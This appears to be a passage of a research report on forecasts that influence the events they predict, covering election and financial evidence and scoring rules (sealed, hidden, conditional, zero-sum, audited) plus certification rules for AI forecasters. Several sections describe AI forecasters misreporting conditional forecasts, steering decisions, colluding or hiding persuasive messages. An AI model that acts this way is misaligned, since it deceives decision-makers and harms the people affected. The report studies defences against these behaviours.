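The game and the field experiments don't directly contradict each other. Players in the game saw a probability seconds before a decision that cost a dollar, with no sense of civic duty and few other sources of information. Participants in the field experiments learned about close results or polls, and none of the experiments tested the effect of a trusted forecaster publishing a 90% chance of victory. Such forecasts probably have a real but small effect on turnout.

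A forecast that shifts only a few votes can still have a large effect on a candidate's chance of winning. Suppose final margins differ from polling margins with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a forecast moves the margin by half a point in a tied race, it changes the chance of victory by 6.6 percentage points. If one candidate is ten points ahead, the same shift changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A forecast's influence on an election therefore matters mainly in very close races.

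### Donors, journalists and officials

Published probabilities now reach far more people than visit forecasting sites. Westwood and colleagues found that US cable news mentioned election probabilities about 16 times a day in the last three months of the 2016 campaign. CNN has since made a deal to report Kalshi's prices. In *When Predictions Become News*, an essay prompted by the deal, Hall argues that widely broadcast prices probably don't change many votes, because American elections would be much less stable if voters reacted strongly to reports about who was ahead. He worries more that an unexplained price jump would set off accusations of rigging. Hall discloses consulting income from a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, but the experiments he relies on are independent of it.

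In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) thinks that studies of whether forecasts change elections should look at donors, party leaders and journalists rather than voters. A public probability shows members of these groups what the others are probably thinking, which can lead them to act together. A donor who privately doubts a candidate may keep giving until a falling price suggests that other donors are about to stop. After Joe Biden's debate in June 2024, Polymarket's probability that he would withdraw rose from about 19% to 50% within a day. Nechepurenko thinks party figures were then reacting to the price as well as to the debate.

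Nechepurenko and Hall are mostly talking about different people, so both could be right. But only Hall's claim rests on randomised experiments. *Price as Focal Point* says the literature is clear that elites are much more sensitive than voters, and cites Rothschild and Malhotra, among others. Their experiment surveyed the public and didn't compare them with donors or officials. In Biden's case, everyone who saw the price had also seen or heard about the debate. Nechepurenko acknowledges that nobody can separate the price's effect from the debate's with the available data, and that the size of the price's effect is still an open question.

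Nechepurenko also predicts that lasting price movements will influence people more than brief ones, because a lasting movement looks like a settled judgement. After the debate, Donald Trump's price on Polymarket jumped by 11 cents but was only 2 cents above its starting point four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, it jumped by a similar amount and stayed there. The hypothesis is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure what donors or journalists did after either jump, and it estimates part of its credibility index from other researchers' descriptions.

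According to Westwood and colleagues, James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he felt obliged to tell Congress about the reopened investigation into Clinton's emails because he was certain she would win. Confidence in her victory was also reportedly one reason for the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. These decisions may have mattered more than any change in turnout. However, people aren't always right about their own motives, and both Comey and the White House could have concluded from ordinary polls that she would win.

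Researchers could test the claim about donors by sending a party's regular donors win probabilities for a random half of state legislative races, then comparing donations to the two halves. A few hundred races might be enough, since donation amounts provide more information than a yes-or-no outcome. Researchers could also run the test with journalists, measuring the number of stories per race.

It also matters which forecast people see. Nechepurenko cites a study of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election, in which 93% of markets on the small exchange PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest and most widely cited of the three. The platforms differed in many ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the size of a forecast's audience is evidently not a good guide to its accuracy.

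### Finance and epidemics

Financial markets are a good place to look for a forecast's influence because traders react within minutes and leave a public record. The best example is from the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts. At about 8:15 p.m., its live forecast gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Soon afterwards, the betting market PredictIt also put their chances above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. FiveThirtyEight then changed its method.

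Westwood and colleagues treat this as evidence that people still followed forecasts after 2016. Little else was happening in the United States that could have moved bonds, and the only open market was in Britain, where it was one in the morning. The timing fits, and the error was in FiveThirtyEight's model rather than the voting. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them in the same way. Even if the forecast did cause the movement, that would show an effect on prices and other people's forecasts, not on who won the House.

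Interest-rate forecasts are weaker evidence that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, although Nechepurenko describes finance as having the strongest evidence. CME's FedWatch tool uses futures prices to calculate the chance that the Federal Reserve will change interest rates. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, its probability of a rate cut in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Traders and journalists used the new number, but the inflation figure also gave the Federal Reserve a reason not to cut rates. The fall in the probability therefore doesn't show that the forecast influenced the decision. To estimate that influence, a researcher would need changes in the probability that were unrelated to the economy.

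Epidemic forecasts can have much larger consequences, and their effects are harder to isolate. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that, without further action or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 cases of Ebola by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. The two countries eventually reported about 25,000. Data from one outbreak aren't enough to tell how much of the difference, if any, was due to the forecast. President Obama had announced a military deployment to help fight the outbreak a week before the estimate came out, people in the affected areas were also changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the model may have been too pessimistic.

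The estimate also described only what would happen if nobody did more. People did more, so the final count doesn't show that it was wrong. Health agencies could learn more from routine forecasts with lower stakes, such as weekly forecasts of hospital admissions for flu. An agency could send these to a random half of districts a few days early and compare how many beds and staff hospitals prepared in each half. That would measure how forecasts affect decisions, the first step in affecting outcomes, without denying anyone an urgent warning.

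### Who acts on AI forecasts

AI forecasts have begun to appear where people might act on them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities for political events, and the reasoning behind them, from three AI forecasting companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Readers can compare these with forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community.

Readers also have more reason to trust AI forecasts now that the best systems score about as well as superforecasters. In July 2026 Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that even a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the AI systems. But neither a system's accuracy nor the publication of its forecasts on a website shows how far readers move towards those forecasts, which decisions they change, or whether any event turned out differently as a result.

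There is better evidence that published numbers influence other forecasts, such as GPT-4.5's near-copies of market prices on ForecastBench. Nechepurenko says that financial data services already include market probabilities, that AI tools summarise them for analysts, and that some automated trading systems use them. If many systems use the same price, they may react in the same direction at nearly the same moment. Nechepurenko calls the larger claims about AI amplification speculative. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that a rich trader could distort a price temporarily, and for longer when other traders followed the price, but they describe whether prices affect real elections as empirically unresolved.

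Measuring the whole path from forecast to event may be impractical for most AI forecasts, but researchers can study it in three parts. The influence slope is roughly

b = r × w × k,

where r is the share of the relevant people who see the forecast, w is how far they move towards it, and k is how much the event's chance would change for each unit of change in everyone's beliefs. Suppose 10% of voters see an AI forecast, they move 30% of the way towards it, and k is 0.2. The slope is then 0.006. Detecting that directly, with forecasts 20 points from what people already believed, would take nearly three million questions in each group.

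For Harle's reservoir, only the operator's beliefs matter. If the operator reads every forecast, shifts their belief 90% of the way towards it, and cuts the chance of a flood by 0.55 points for each extra point of belief, the slope is about −0.5. A forecaster can therefore have far more influence through one attentive reader like this than through a million casual readers.

The first two parts are fairly easy to measure. The operator of an AI forecaster can count its readers and find out which ones make relevant decisions. To measure w, the operator can ask readers for their own probabilities, show the AI forecast to a random half of them, and ask everyone again. A reader who goes from 40% to 46% after seeing a forecast of 60% has moved 30% of the way. The answers from the other half show how much people revise without seeing the forecast. Bright Line Watch already collects experts' forecasts,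 so it could run this experiment on its own questions.

An operator has to estimate the third part, k, from what people do. It can ask its largest customers to record their plans before they see a forecast and their decisions afterwards. If seeing a forecast of 80% instead of 50% never changes a reservoir release, a donation or a trade, the forecast's influence slope is probably close to zero, however many people read it.

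## Ways to score a forecaster that can influence outcomes

Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a bank will fail within a year, and the bank's regulator reads the forecast. The chance of failure is 80% if the regulator does nothing and 25% if it gives the bank an emergency loan, which it does whenever the forecast is above 50%. These numbers come from Boeken (2026), *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*. The AI has no correct answer, because a forecast of 80% leads to the loan and lowers the chance to 25%, while a forecast of 25% leads to no loan and an 80% chance. Its best expected Brier score is 0.25, which it gets by forecasting 50%, and someone who knew nothing about banks could get the same score that way.

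Several methods can score such a forecaster more fairly. The simplest only requires people to keep a secret, while the most demanding require a regulator to randomise its decisions or an auditor to know the true probabilities.

### Sealed forecasts

The AI's operator can keep the forecast secret until the year is over. If the regulator would leave the bank alone without seeing a forecast, the chance of failure is 80% whatever the AI forecasts. An ordinary proper score then works as intended, and the honest forecast of 80% has the best expected Brier score, 0.16.

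To prove later that nobody changed the forecast, the operator can publish a hash of the file containing it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different code. If the file contains only "80%", an outsider could discover the forecast by calculating the hashes for all 101 whole percentages and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. The operator's staff can still read the forecast and trade on it, so it is better for an independent organiser to run the AI and hold the files.

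A track record of sealed forecasts shows how well the AI can predict, but not how it behaves when people can read its forecasts. A system that sought influence would have no reason to misreport a sealed forecast, but might still exaggerate in one that a regulator would read. A regulator also can't act on a forecast while it is sealed.

If people need to see the forecasts, forecasting only a short time ahead can provide some of the same protection. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland that used short-term forecasts so that new public health measures would have little time to change the numbers.

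### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to publish most forecasts without rewarding influence. (Their "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions, not a blockchain system.) It works as follows:

1. The AI commits to a forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will see it. There is a small chance, say 5%, that nobody will.
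3. If the forecast stays hidden, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores it.
4. If people see the forecast, the AI gets a reward of zero, whatever happens.

The AI has to choose its number before the draw. If h is the chance of hiding the forecast and p₀ is the chance of the event when nobody reads it, a forecast of f has an expected Brier penalty of

h[(f − p₀)² + p₀(1 − p₀)].

Only unread forecasts are scored, so the forecast can't change p₀, and the AI does best by reporting p₀. For the bank, p₀ is 80%, the figure the regulator needs when deciding whether to make a loan.

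The published forecasts will look very inaccurate. When the AI forecasts 80%, the regulator makes the loan, and only 25% of the banks fail. An outsider who scored these forecasts in the usual way would get an average of 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difference with a simulation in which a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. For that company, only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

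Hiding forecasts can be harmful. To score 200 forecasts at a 5% hiding rate, the AI would have to make 4,000. If the regulator would have rescued all 200 banks whose forecasts were hidden, hiding them would cause about 110 more failures. No regulator should accept that, but a city could easily withhold one traffic forecast in twenty. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the hiding happens only inside the model that the AI uses to plan. Users still see every real forecast, but they have to trust the AI's model of what would happen if nobody read its answer.

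The method also fails if someone replaces the missing forecast. Suppose the regulator buys a forecast from another company whenever the first is hidden, and makes the loan because of it. The first AI will anticipate this and forecast 25%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second AI the same question after hiding the first one's answer. This restriction may be hard to enforce because so many companies sell AI forecasts.

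The proof assumes that the AI optimizes only its score on the current question. A company also cares about its customers, who will see the published forecasts go wrong and may not understand why. An AI that writes a long explanation also has more ways to influence readers than one that gives only a number. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the AI to a short list of safe answers. That would stop it from hiding a persuasive message in its reasoning, but the number could still affect events.

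A forecast that assumes nobody reads it must still account for the chance that the regulator rescues the bank anyway. If the regulator makes a loan 30% of the time on its own judgement, the honest answer is 63.5%, a weighted average of the probabilities with and without a loan. A regulator that wants both probabilities has to ask for each one.

### A forecast for each decision

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event for each value of some other variable. Here the AI would forecast a 25% chance that the bank fails with a loan and an 80% chance that it fails without one. Both numbers can be correct, and they stay correct after the regulator reads them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes conditional forecasts of future temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

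This works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the variable that the AI conditions on. In symbols, the requirement is

P(outcome | decision, forecast) = P(outcome | decision).

Once we know whether the regulator made the loan, the forecast should give us no further information about whether the bank will fail. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome "forecast-invariant" when this holds. They prove that if we know only which variables can affect which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the decision separates the forecast from the outcome in this way.

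The condition would fail if the forecast leaked to depositors. If they read that the bank has an 80% chance of failing without a loan, they may withdraw their money before the regulator decides. The AI would then need to make its forecast conditional on withdrawals as well, or send it to the regulator privately.

The condition also fails if the regulator has information that the AI lacks. Suppose it makes loans either because of a forecast or because its inspectors have found something alarming. If it rescues a bank that the AI considered safe, the inspectors have probably found a serious problem, so such banks might fail more often than the AI predicted. Giving the AI the inspectors' reports would solve this.

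**Ordinary scores can still reward a lie.** The regulator makes only one decision per bank, so only one of the two forecasts is tested. If the AI is honest, the regulator makes the loan, and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the AI falsely says that a loan would raise the chance of failure to 90%, the regulator doesn't lend, and the false forecast is never tested. The AI is then scored only on its honest forecast of an 80% chance of failure without a loan, which has a lower and therefore better expected score of 0.16. The lie makes the bank more than three times as likely to fail, but it improves the AI's score because a probable failure is easier to predict than an uncertain rescue.

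*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. A type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An AI scored on accuracy gets its best score by predicting that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, so that the hospital withholds that care.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score prevents this in general if some events are easier to predict than others. Under some decision rules, the AI can gain by misstating the forecast that gets tested.

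### Two repairs for conditional forecasts

One fix is to reward the AI for good decisions as well as accuracy. Boeken and colleagues score an expert by how well the chosen option turns out, then add a small accuracy score for the forecast that was tested. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues had already considered asking an expert for a recommendation instead of a set of predictions.

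Suppose the regulator values a surviving bank at 1 and a failed one at 0. On average the loan is worth 0.75 and doing nothing is worth 0.20, a gap of 0.55. The AI's score, where higher is now better, could be

value of the outcome + 0.5 × (1 − Brier score).

If the AI gives both forecasts honestly, the result is a loan and its expected score is 1.16. If it lies about the loan, its expected score is 0.62. If it steers the regulator to the right decision but says 40% instead of 25%, its expected score is 1.145, so it also has a reason to state the tested number correctly.

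The weight on accuracy, 0.5 here, has to be smaller than the gap between the options, or the AI might again prefer the more predictable one. This is a problem when the options are close. If the regulator considers a loan half as bad as a failure, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the weight must shrink too. The regulator also has to express its goals as a number. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that some outcomes could change the decision-maker's goals or its ability to report them.

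The method has two further drawbacks when used for a track record. It gives the forecaster a direct stake in the bank's survival, and so a reason to tamper with evidence of a failure. It also makes an AI that advises on healthy banks look better than an equally skilful one that advises on weak banks.

The other repair removes predictability from the score. Steering improves a Brier score by making events more predictable, so Boeken and colleagues score only the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. The true chance is unknown, but the organiser can estimate the gap from a group of events. If n banks receive the same forecast f and the same treatment, and a share s of them fail, the estimate is

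(s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1).

The last term corrects for luck, since even a perfect forecast won't match the share of failures in a small group. If the AI gives each of ten rescued banks a 25% chance of failing and three fail, the estimated error is −0.021. The true error can't be negative, but the estimates average out to the right value over many groups. Boeken and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with samples of 2 to 46 events.

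This repair also works for some single forecasts. In an earlier example, a forecast of p made an event's true chance 0.3 + 0.5p, and the Brier score rewarded an AI for saying 100%. If the AI is scored only on the squared gap between its forecast and the true chance, saying 100% has a penalty of 0.04, while the honest forecast of 60% has none.

However, this score removes the reward for lying but doesn't reward honesty about untested options. An AI that lies about the loan and correctly says 80% for a bank left alone has a gap of zero, the same as an honest AI. The score therefore wouldn't discourage the lie if the AI's operator had bet on the bank's failure. The method also needs at least two similar events, and preferably many more, for each decision the regulator makes. That is realistic for hospital patients or small loans, but not for large banks.

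### Giving every decision some chance

To discourage lies about an option, the decision-maker has to choose it sometimes, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. This idea comes from research on decision markets, where forecasters predict the result of each possible decision and someone uses the predictions to choose. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues propose keeping forecasters honest by choosing at random, with better-looking options more likely but none impossible. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) summarises their theorem that a decision market is strictly proper if and only if the decision is random and every option has a chance above zero.

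If a regulator randomizes its decisions but doesn't change the score, an AI can still score better by lying. Suppose the regulator follows the better-looking forecast 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. Under the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, an honest AI has an expected score of 0.186. An AI that falsely says a loan would lead to a 90% chance of failure has an expected score of 0.183, because the regulator rarely tests that forecast.

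The organiser therefore divides each score by the probability of the decision the regulator made. If that decision had a 5% chance, its score is multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets how rarely it counts. The expected total is then the sum of the scores for both options, regardless of which one the AI makes more likely. The honest forecast now has an expected total of 0.1875 + 0.16, or about 0.35, and the dishonest one has 0.77.

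If an option had no chance of being chosen, no weight could correct for that, and the AI could say anything about the option without affecting its score. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know the exact chances in advance, as long as they trust that none is zero. Whoever calculates the scores does need the exact chance of the option that was chosen.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that randomising sometimes requires the regulator to do what it believes to be wrong. Leaving 5% of these banks without a loan would cause about 27 more failures per 1,000 banks. Reducing the share to 1% would cut that to five or six, but the outcome of each bank left without a loan would then count 100 times, so a handful of banks would dominate the track record. A regulator may also promise to randomise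 and then refuse when a large bank is in danger. If forecasters expect this, the incentive disappears.

The creditworthiness paper describes a way to avoid deliberate randomness. Several forecasters report at the same time, without seeing one another's answers, and the decision-maker follows the combined reports. None of the forecasters knows which option the combined reports will favour, so each has a reason to get every forecast right. This requires some technical conditions, and the forecasters must be really uncertain about what the others will say. AI systems built on the same model might predict one another too well for it to work.

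### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's method also uses several forecasters, but each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores always add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

Suppose Alder and Birch, two AI forecasters, both give the regulator conditional forecasts, and f₁ and f₂ are their forecasts for the option it chooses. If q is the true chance of failure under that option, the expected difference between their Brier scores is

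(f₁ − q)² − (f₂ − q)².

The term for unpredictability has cancelled out. Steering the regulator towards an easier question helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains on the other.

The regulator also needs a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it takes the most favourable forecast that anyone has given for each option, then chooses the option that looks best. Two dishonest situations show why this works:

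- Both forecasters say that a loan would lead to an 85% chance of failure, so the regulator leaves the bank alone. Birch can now say 25%, which is true. The regulator makes the loan, and Birch beats Alder by 0.36.
- Both say that a bank left alone has only a 10% chance of failing. Birch can switch to the true 80%. The regulator still acts on Alder's 10%, and Birch wins by 0.49.

In either case a forecaster gains by telling the truth, so the lie is not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing only its own answer. Hudson proved that with two or more forecasters who all know the true chances, honesty is an equilibrium, and the regulator makes the best decision in every equilibrium. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score for a single forecaster can achieve this if it treats all outcomes alike. Hudson also proved that, among scores that treat outcomes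 and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can.

The theorem guarantees accurate forecasts only for the chosen option. Forecasts for the others can be somewhat wrong, though not so wrong that a rival could profit by getting the regulator to test them. A regulator that wants accurate forecasts for more options can choose at random among only those it would be willing to take, so it never has to risk a disastrous one. For a long list, it can ask forecasters to compare one half of the options with the other, then repeat this with the better half, which would take about ten rounds for a thousand options.

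Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulated world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately let models learn how their forecasts changed a simulated decision-maker's choice. Models with no safeguard became very accurate about the chosen actions because they had learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and the benefit to the decision-maker kept rising.

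In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. These results are encouraging, but they come from a world with eight actions, which is far simpler than a banking system.

Subtracting a rival's score doesn't remove the incentive to steer outcomes if the forecasts are unconditional. In the earlier example, the event's true chance is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is Alder's published forecast. If Birch says 50%, Alder beats Birch by 0.01 if it honestly says 60%, but by 0.05 if it says 100%, because that raises the event's chance to 80%, further from Birch's forecast. ForecastBench subtracts the market's score on market questions, which adjusts for difficulty but would not stop a forecaster from steering.

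Hudson's theorem also assumes that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose only Alder knows about a fraud, and so knows that a loan would raise the bank's chance of failure to 85%. Birch, unaware of the fraud, forecasts 25%. The regulator acts on the more favourable forecast and makes the loan. Alder easily outscores Birch, but the bank would have been slightly safer without the loan.

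The forecasters could also collude. If Alder and Birch agree to tell the same lie, both score zero, just as they would if both were honest. Independent companies would be tempted to break the agreement, because the one that told the truth would win, but two copies of the same AI, or two products from one company, might not be. Forecasters might also gain more from an outside stake, such as a bet on the bank's failure, than from a better score.

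Two forecasters can reach the same wrong answer without colluding. If they run on similar models and both believe that loans never help, neither will correct the other, and both will again score zero. A zero-sum score shows which forecaster is better but not whether either is accurate, so a track record also needs an absolute measure, such as accuracy on sealed questions.

### Fixed fees and audits

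*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* considers whether the threat of an audit could keep a forecaster honest. An auditor sometimes investigates and penalizes the forecaster, and is more likely to catch a forecast that is further from the truth. The truth here is the event's probability before anyone publishes a forecast, so the honest forecast for the bank is 80% if the regulator would otherwise leave the bank alone.

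The paper proves that adding audits to a proper score doesn't fully solve the problem, however large the penalty. Suppose an event has a chance p without a forecast, and publication moves that chance a fraction b of the way towards the published number. If the expected audit penalty is ½k times the square of the misstatement, a forecaster with a Brier score does best by reporting

p + b(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4b),

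provided that k is greater than 4b − 2 and the answer lies between 0% and 100%. When p is 60% and b is 0.2, the best report without audits is 63.3%. With k at 10, it falls to 60.4%. Stronger audits bring it closer to 60%, but it never gets there, because the gain from a tiny exaggeration is always larger than the expected penalty.

The proposed remedy is to stop rewarding accuracy and instead pay the forecaster a fixed fee, minus a penalty if it fails an audit. The forecaster can then affect only its expected penalty, which is lowest when it reports the truth.

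The auditor has to know the true probability, or at least recognise when a forecast is far from it. But an auditor who knew that the bank had an 80% chance of failing wouldn't need the AI. It might be more practical to check whether the forecaster reported what it believed, by looking at its working or by running the same AI on the same evidence under seal. A forecaster that passes such a check can still be badly informed, though, and the fixed fee gives it no reason to learn more.

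The paper also leaves open how to penalise an algorithm. A regulator could fine the company that operates the AI, and the company could use failed audits in training. That might work, but the AI would then learn to satisfy the auditor, even when the auditor is mistaken.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the decision-maker can give up. For a large bank in trouble, hiding forecasts and randomising loans are unacceptable, and there are too few similar banks to estimate errors by group. The regulator's best option is probably to ask several independently built AI systems for private conditional forecasts, score those forecasts against one another, and test the same systems on sealed forecasts about less critical questions.

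| Situation | Method | What it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the forecasts yet | Sealed forecasts | No leaks | Can use ordinary forecasting questions |
| There are many low-stakes forecasts, and readers want to know what would happen without them | Score only randomly hidden forecasts | No substitute forecasts | Simulation with 26 fictional companies |
| One decision-maker has a measurable goal and clearly different options | Conditional forecasts, with a reward for good decisions | All influence passes through the decision | Proof |
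| Many similar cases get the same forecast | Conditional forecasts, scored by estimated error | At least two outcomes for each decision made | Proof and synthetic data |
| Every option is acceptable | Randomised decisions with weighted scores | A known chance for each option | Proof |
| Several independent forecasters have similar information | Conditional forecasts, scored jointly | No collusion and few shared errors | Proof and a small simulation |
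| An auditor can judge the true probability | Fixed fee and audits | Penalties that matter to the forecaster | Proof and numerical examples |

Conditional forecasts such as the climate scenarios are already in public use, but the special scores for them are much less tested. Armstrong and O'Rourke, Boeken and colleagues, and Hudson all used invented data. Medical trials would be a good place to start testing the scores on real data, since they already assign treatments at random. AI systems could forecast the results of each treatment before a trial began, and the trial would test every forecast. Researchers could also test whether the scores prevent steering by letting the forecasts slightly shift the odds of assigning each treatment, from 50:50 to perhaps 60:40, where doctors consider the treatments equally acceptable.

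## What a credential should require and disclose

Fair scoring rules protect customers only if somebody independent applies them. Nobody appears to certify AI forecasters formally yet, so leaderboards largely serve as credentials. A company can advertise that its system outranks superforecasters on ForecastBench without telling customers what it had bet on, how many outcomes people disputed or whether it has since changed the system.

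According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system enters ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of the system's dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after submission, and the main leaderboard after 50 days. Those thresholds are enough for a research benchmark, but a bank or health agency might rely on a credential for a year, and that reliance could change the events that the system forecasts.

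### What certifiers can borrow from regulators

US law lets a supervised exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This requirement, Core Principle 3, covers wheat futures as well as bets on elections, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces it. In its *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement*, the CFTC asks exchanges to show that the price series for a cash-settled contract is "reliable, acceptable, publicly available, and timely". A certifier could ask the same of any resolution source. Readings from the thermometer at the Paris airport were public and timely, but a single sensor was not a reliable source once people had bet heavily on it.

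In March 2026 CFTC staff applied the principle to prediction markets. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, summarises their advice: the danger is greater when one person or a small group can decide the outcome, as with an injury, and smaller when it depends on many people's performance over a long period. In September the staff went further. As Randall (2026) reports in *CFTC flags manipulation risk in prediction market contracts tied to individual conduct*, they now presume that a contract is open to manipulation if it depends on whether a named person says certain words, attends an event or meets somebody. An exchange that wants to list one has to show that:

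- the person has professional or legal duties that would deter cheating;
- outsiders can't easily bribe, trick or pressure the person;
- others can verify what the person did;
- the exchange's surveillance and limits on bets suit that particular contract.

The second test would have helped Emanuel Fabian, the reporter whom bettors threatened over his account of a missile strike. The guidance doesn't ban such contracts or create new legal duties.

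Penalties alone may not deter manipulation. George Santos, a former congressman, traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about it. Randall reports that he had to return about $17,570 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading on supervised platforms for three years. Ignoring the ban, someone facing those terms would expect to profit from the same scheme if the chance of detection was below about 50%.

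In June the CFTC proposed a rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), for contracts involving crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. Under the proposal, the agency would consider whether a contract's settlement criteria are clear, objective and publicly verifiable, and whether the exchange has a suitable way to settle disputes. The CFTC calls war contracts highly likely to be against the public interest, partly because reliable information is scarce during fighting. A US exchange would therefore have struggled to list the market on Myrnohrad's capture. The agency approved a final rule with the same title on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The press release gave no details of the provisions, which may differ from the proposal.

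These tests are a good basis for admitting questions, but certifiers shouldn't copy how exchanges apply them. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains that exchanges can certify their own contracts and list them without prior review. An AI developer with the same freedom would be tempted to choose questions that suited its system. Self-certification can also allow poorly designed contracts. Dai and colleagues argue that very short contracts on asset prices raise the concern behind Core Principle 3, yet Kalshi now lists fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver.

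The CFTC's proposal counts it in a contract's favour if businesses use the price to make decisions, such as how to staff a restaurant near a stadium. A certifier should instead treat such use as a reason to check whether the forecast changes the outcome. The CFTC does recognise the danger of prices influencing decisions in an extreme case, where people planning an attack could bet that it won't happen, pushing its apparent probability down and drawing the authorities' attention elsewhere.

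The Libor scandal led to rules for running a trustworthy measurement. Libor was an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of what it would cost them to borrow, and traders at several banks persuaded colleagues to submit numbers that helped their bets. In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) responded with 19 *Principles for Financial Benchmarks*. Under these principles, a benchmark's administrator should manage conflicts of interest, base the figure on real transactions where possible, and publish the method, including which data take priority. The administrator should also keep records for five years, commission independent audits, and have complaints investigated by staff who weren't involved in the original decision.

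Nearly all of this also applies to resolving questions. But the IOSCO principles offer little guidance on judging the forecaster, because a benchmark measures the present and nobody later scores it against an outcome.

Credit ratings are a closer match. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and a downgrade can make default more likely by raising the borrower's costs. When agencies downgraded the insurer AIG in September 2008, its contracts required it to post billions of dollars in extra collateral within days.

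US rules bar a credit rating agency from rating a company whose securities the agency or the responsible analyst directly owns. Agencies must also publish how often borrowers with each rating later defaulted. European rules require agencies to announce in advance when they will rate governments, publish those ratings outside trading hours, and give a borrower a full working day to point out factual errors.

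A certifier can adopt the ownership ban and the advance timetable. Published default rates are less useful because they don't separate the defaults an agency foresaw from any that its downgrade helped to cause. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, and a certifier should avoid that arrangement. AI developers should instead pay into a common fund, and the certifier should assign auditors at random.

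The certification procedure's rules on conflicts, records and complaints come from these regulators. The numerical thresholds, the compulsory sealed subset, the separate scores for questions that a forecast could influence and the triggers for re-examination are this report's own proposals, and nobody has tested them together.

### Choosing questions and resolvers

The developer starts by giving the certifier a fixed version of its system, including its search tools and instructions. Developers often change their systems. Cassi AI, for example, refined its leading forecaster between January and July 2026 while keeping the overall design. Such changes are probably improvements, but customers need to know which version earned the credential.

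The certifier then draws questions at random from a pool that the developer hasn't seen. For each question, it records who could single-handedly change the outcome or how it is recorded, how much money depends on the result, and whether anyone who could affect the event is likely to read the forecast. A question is fragile if one person or instrument could decide the recorded outcome and traders have more than $100,000 at stake in related markets. Using several independent sources or an averaged reading can make the question less fragile. As in the CFTC's September guidance, anyone who wants to treat a doubtful question as safe must justify doing so.

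About 1,000 questions would be a reasonable target. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.12 from question to question. With 225 questions, the margin of error on their average difference is 0.016, which is larger than many gaps between leading forecasters. With 1,000 questions, it is about 0.007.

The certifier also appoints the resolvers and pays them a flat fee. They can't bet on the outcomes or see the forecasts, and an AI resolver can't use the same underlying model as the applicant. Following IOSCO, the resolvers publish a short explanation of each decision, and the certifier keeps the evidence for five years.

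### Declaring financial positions

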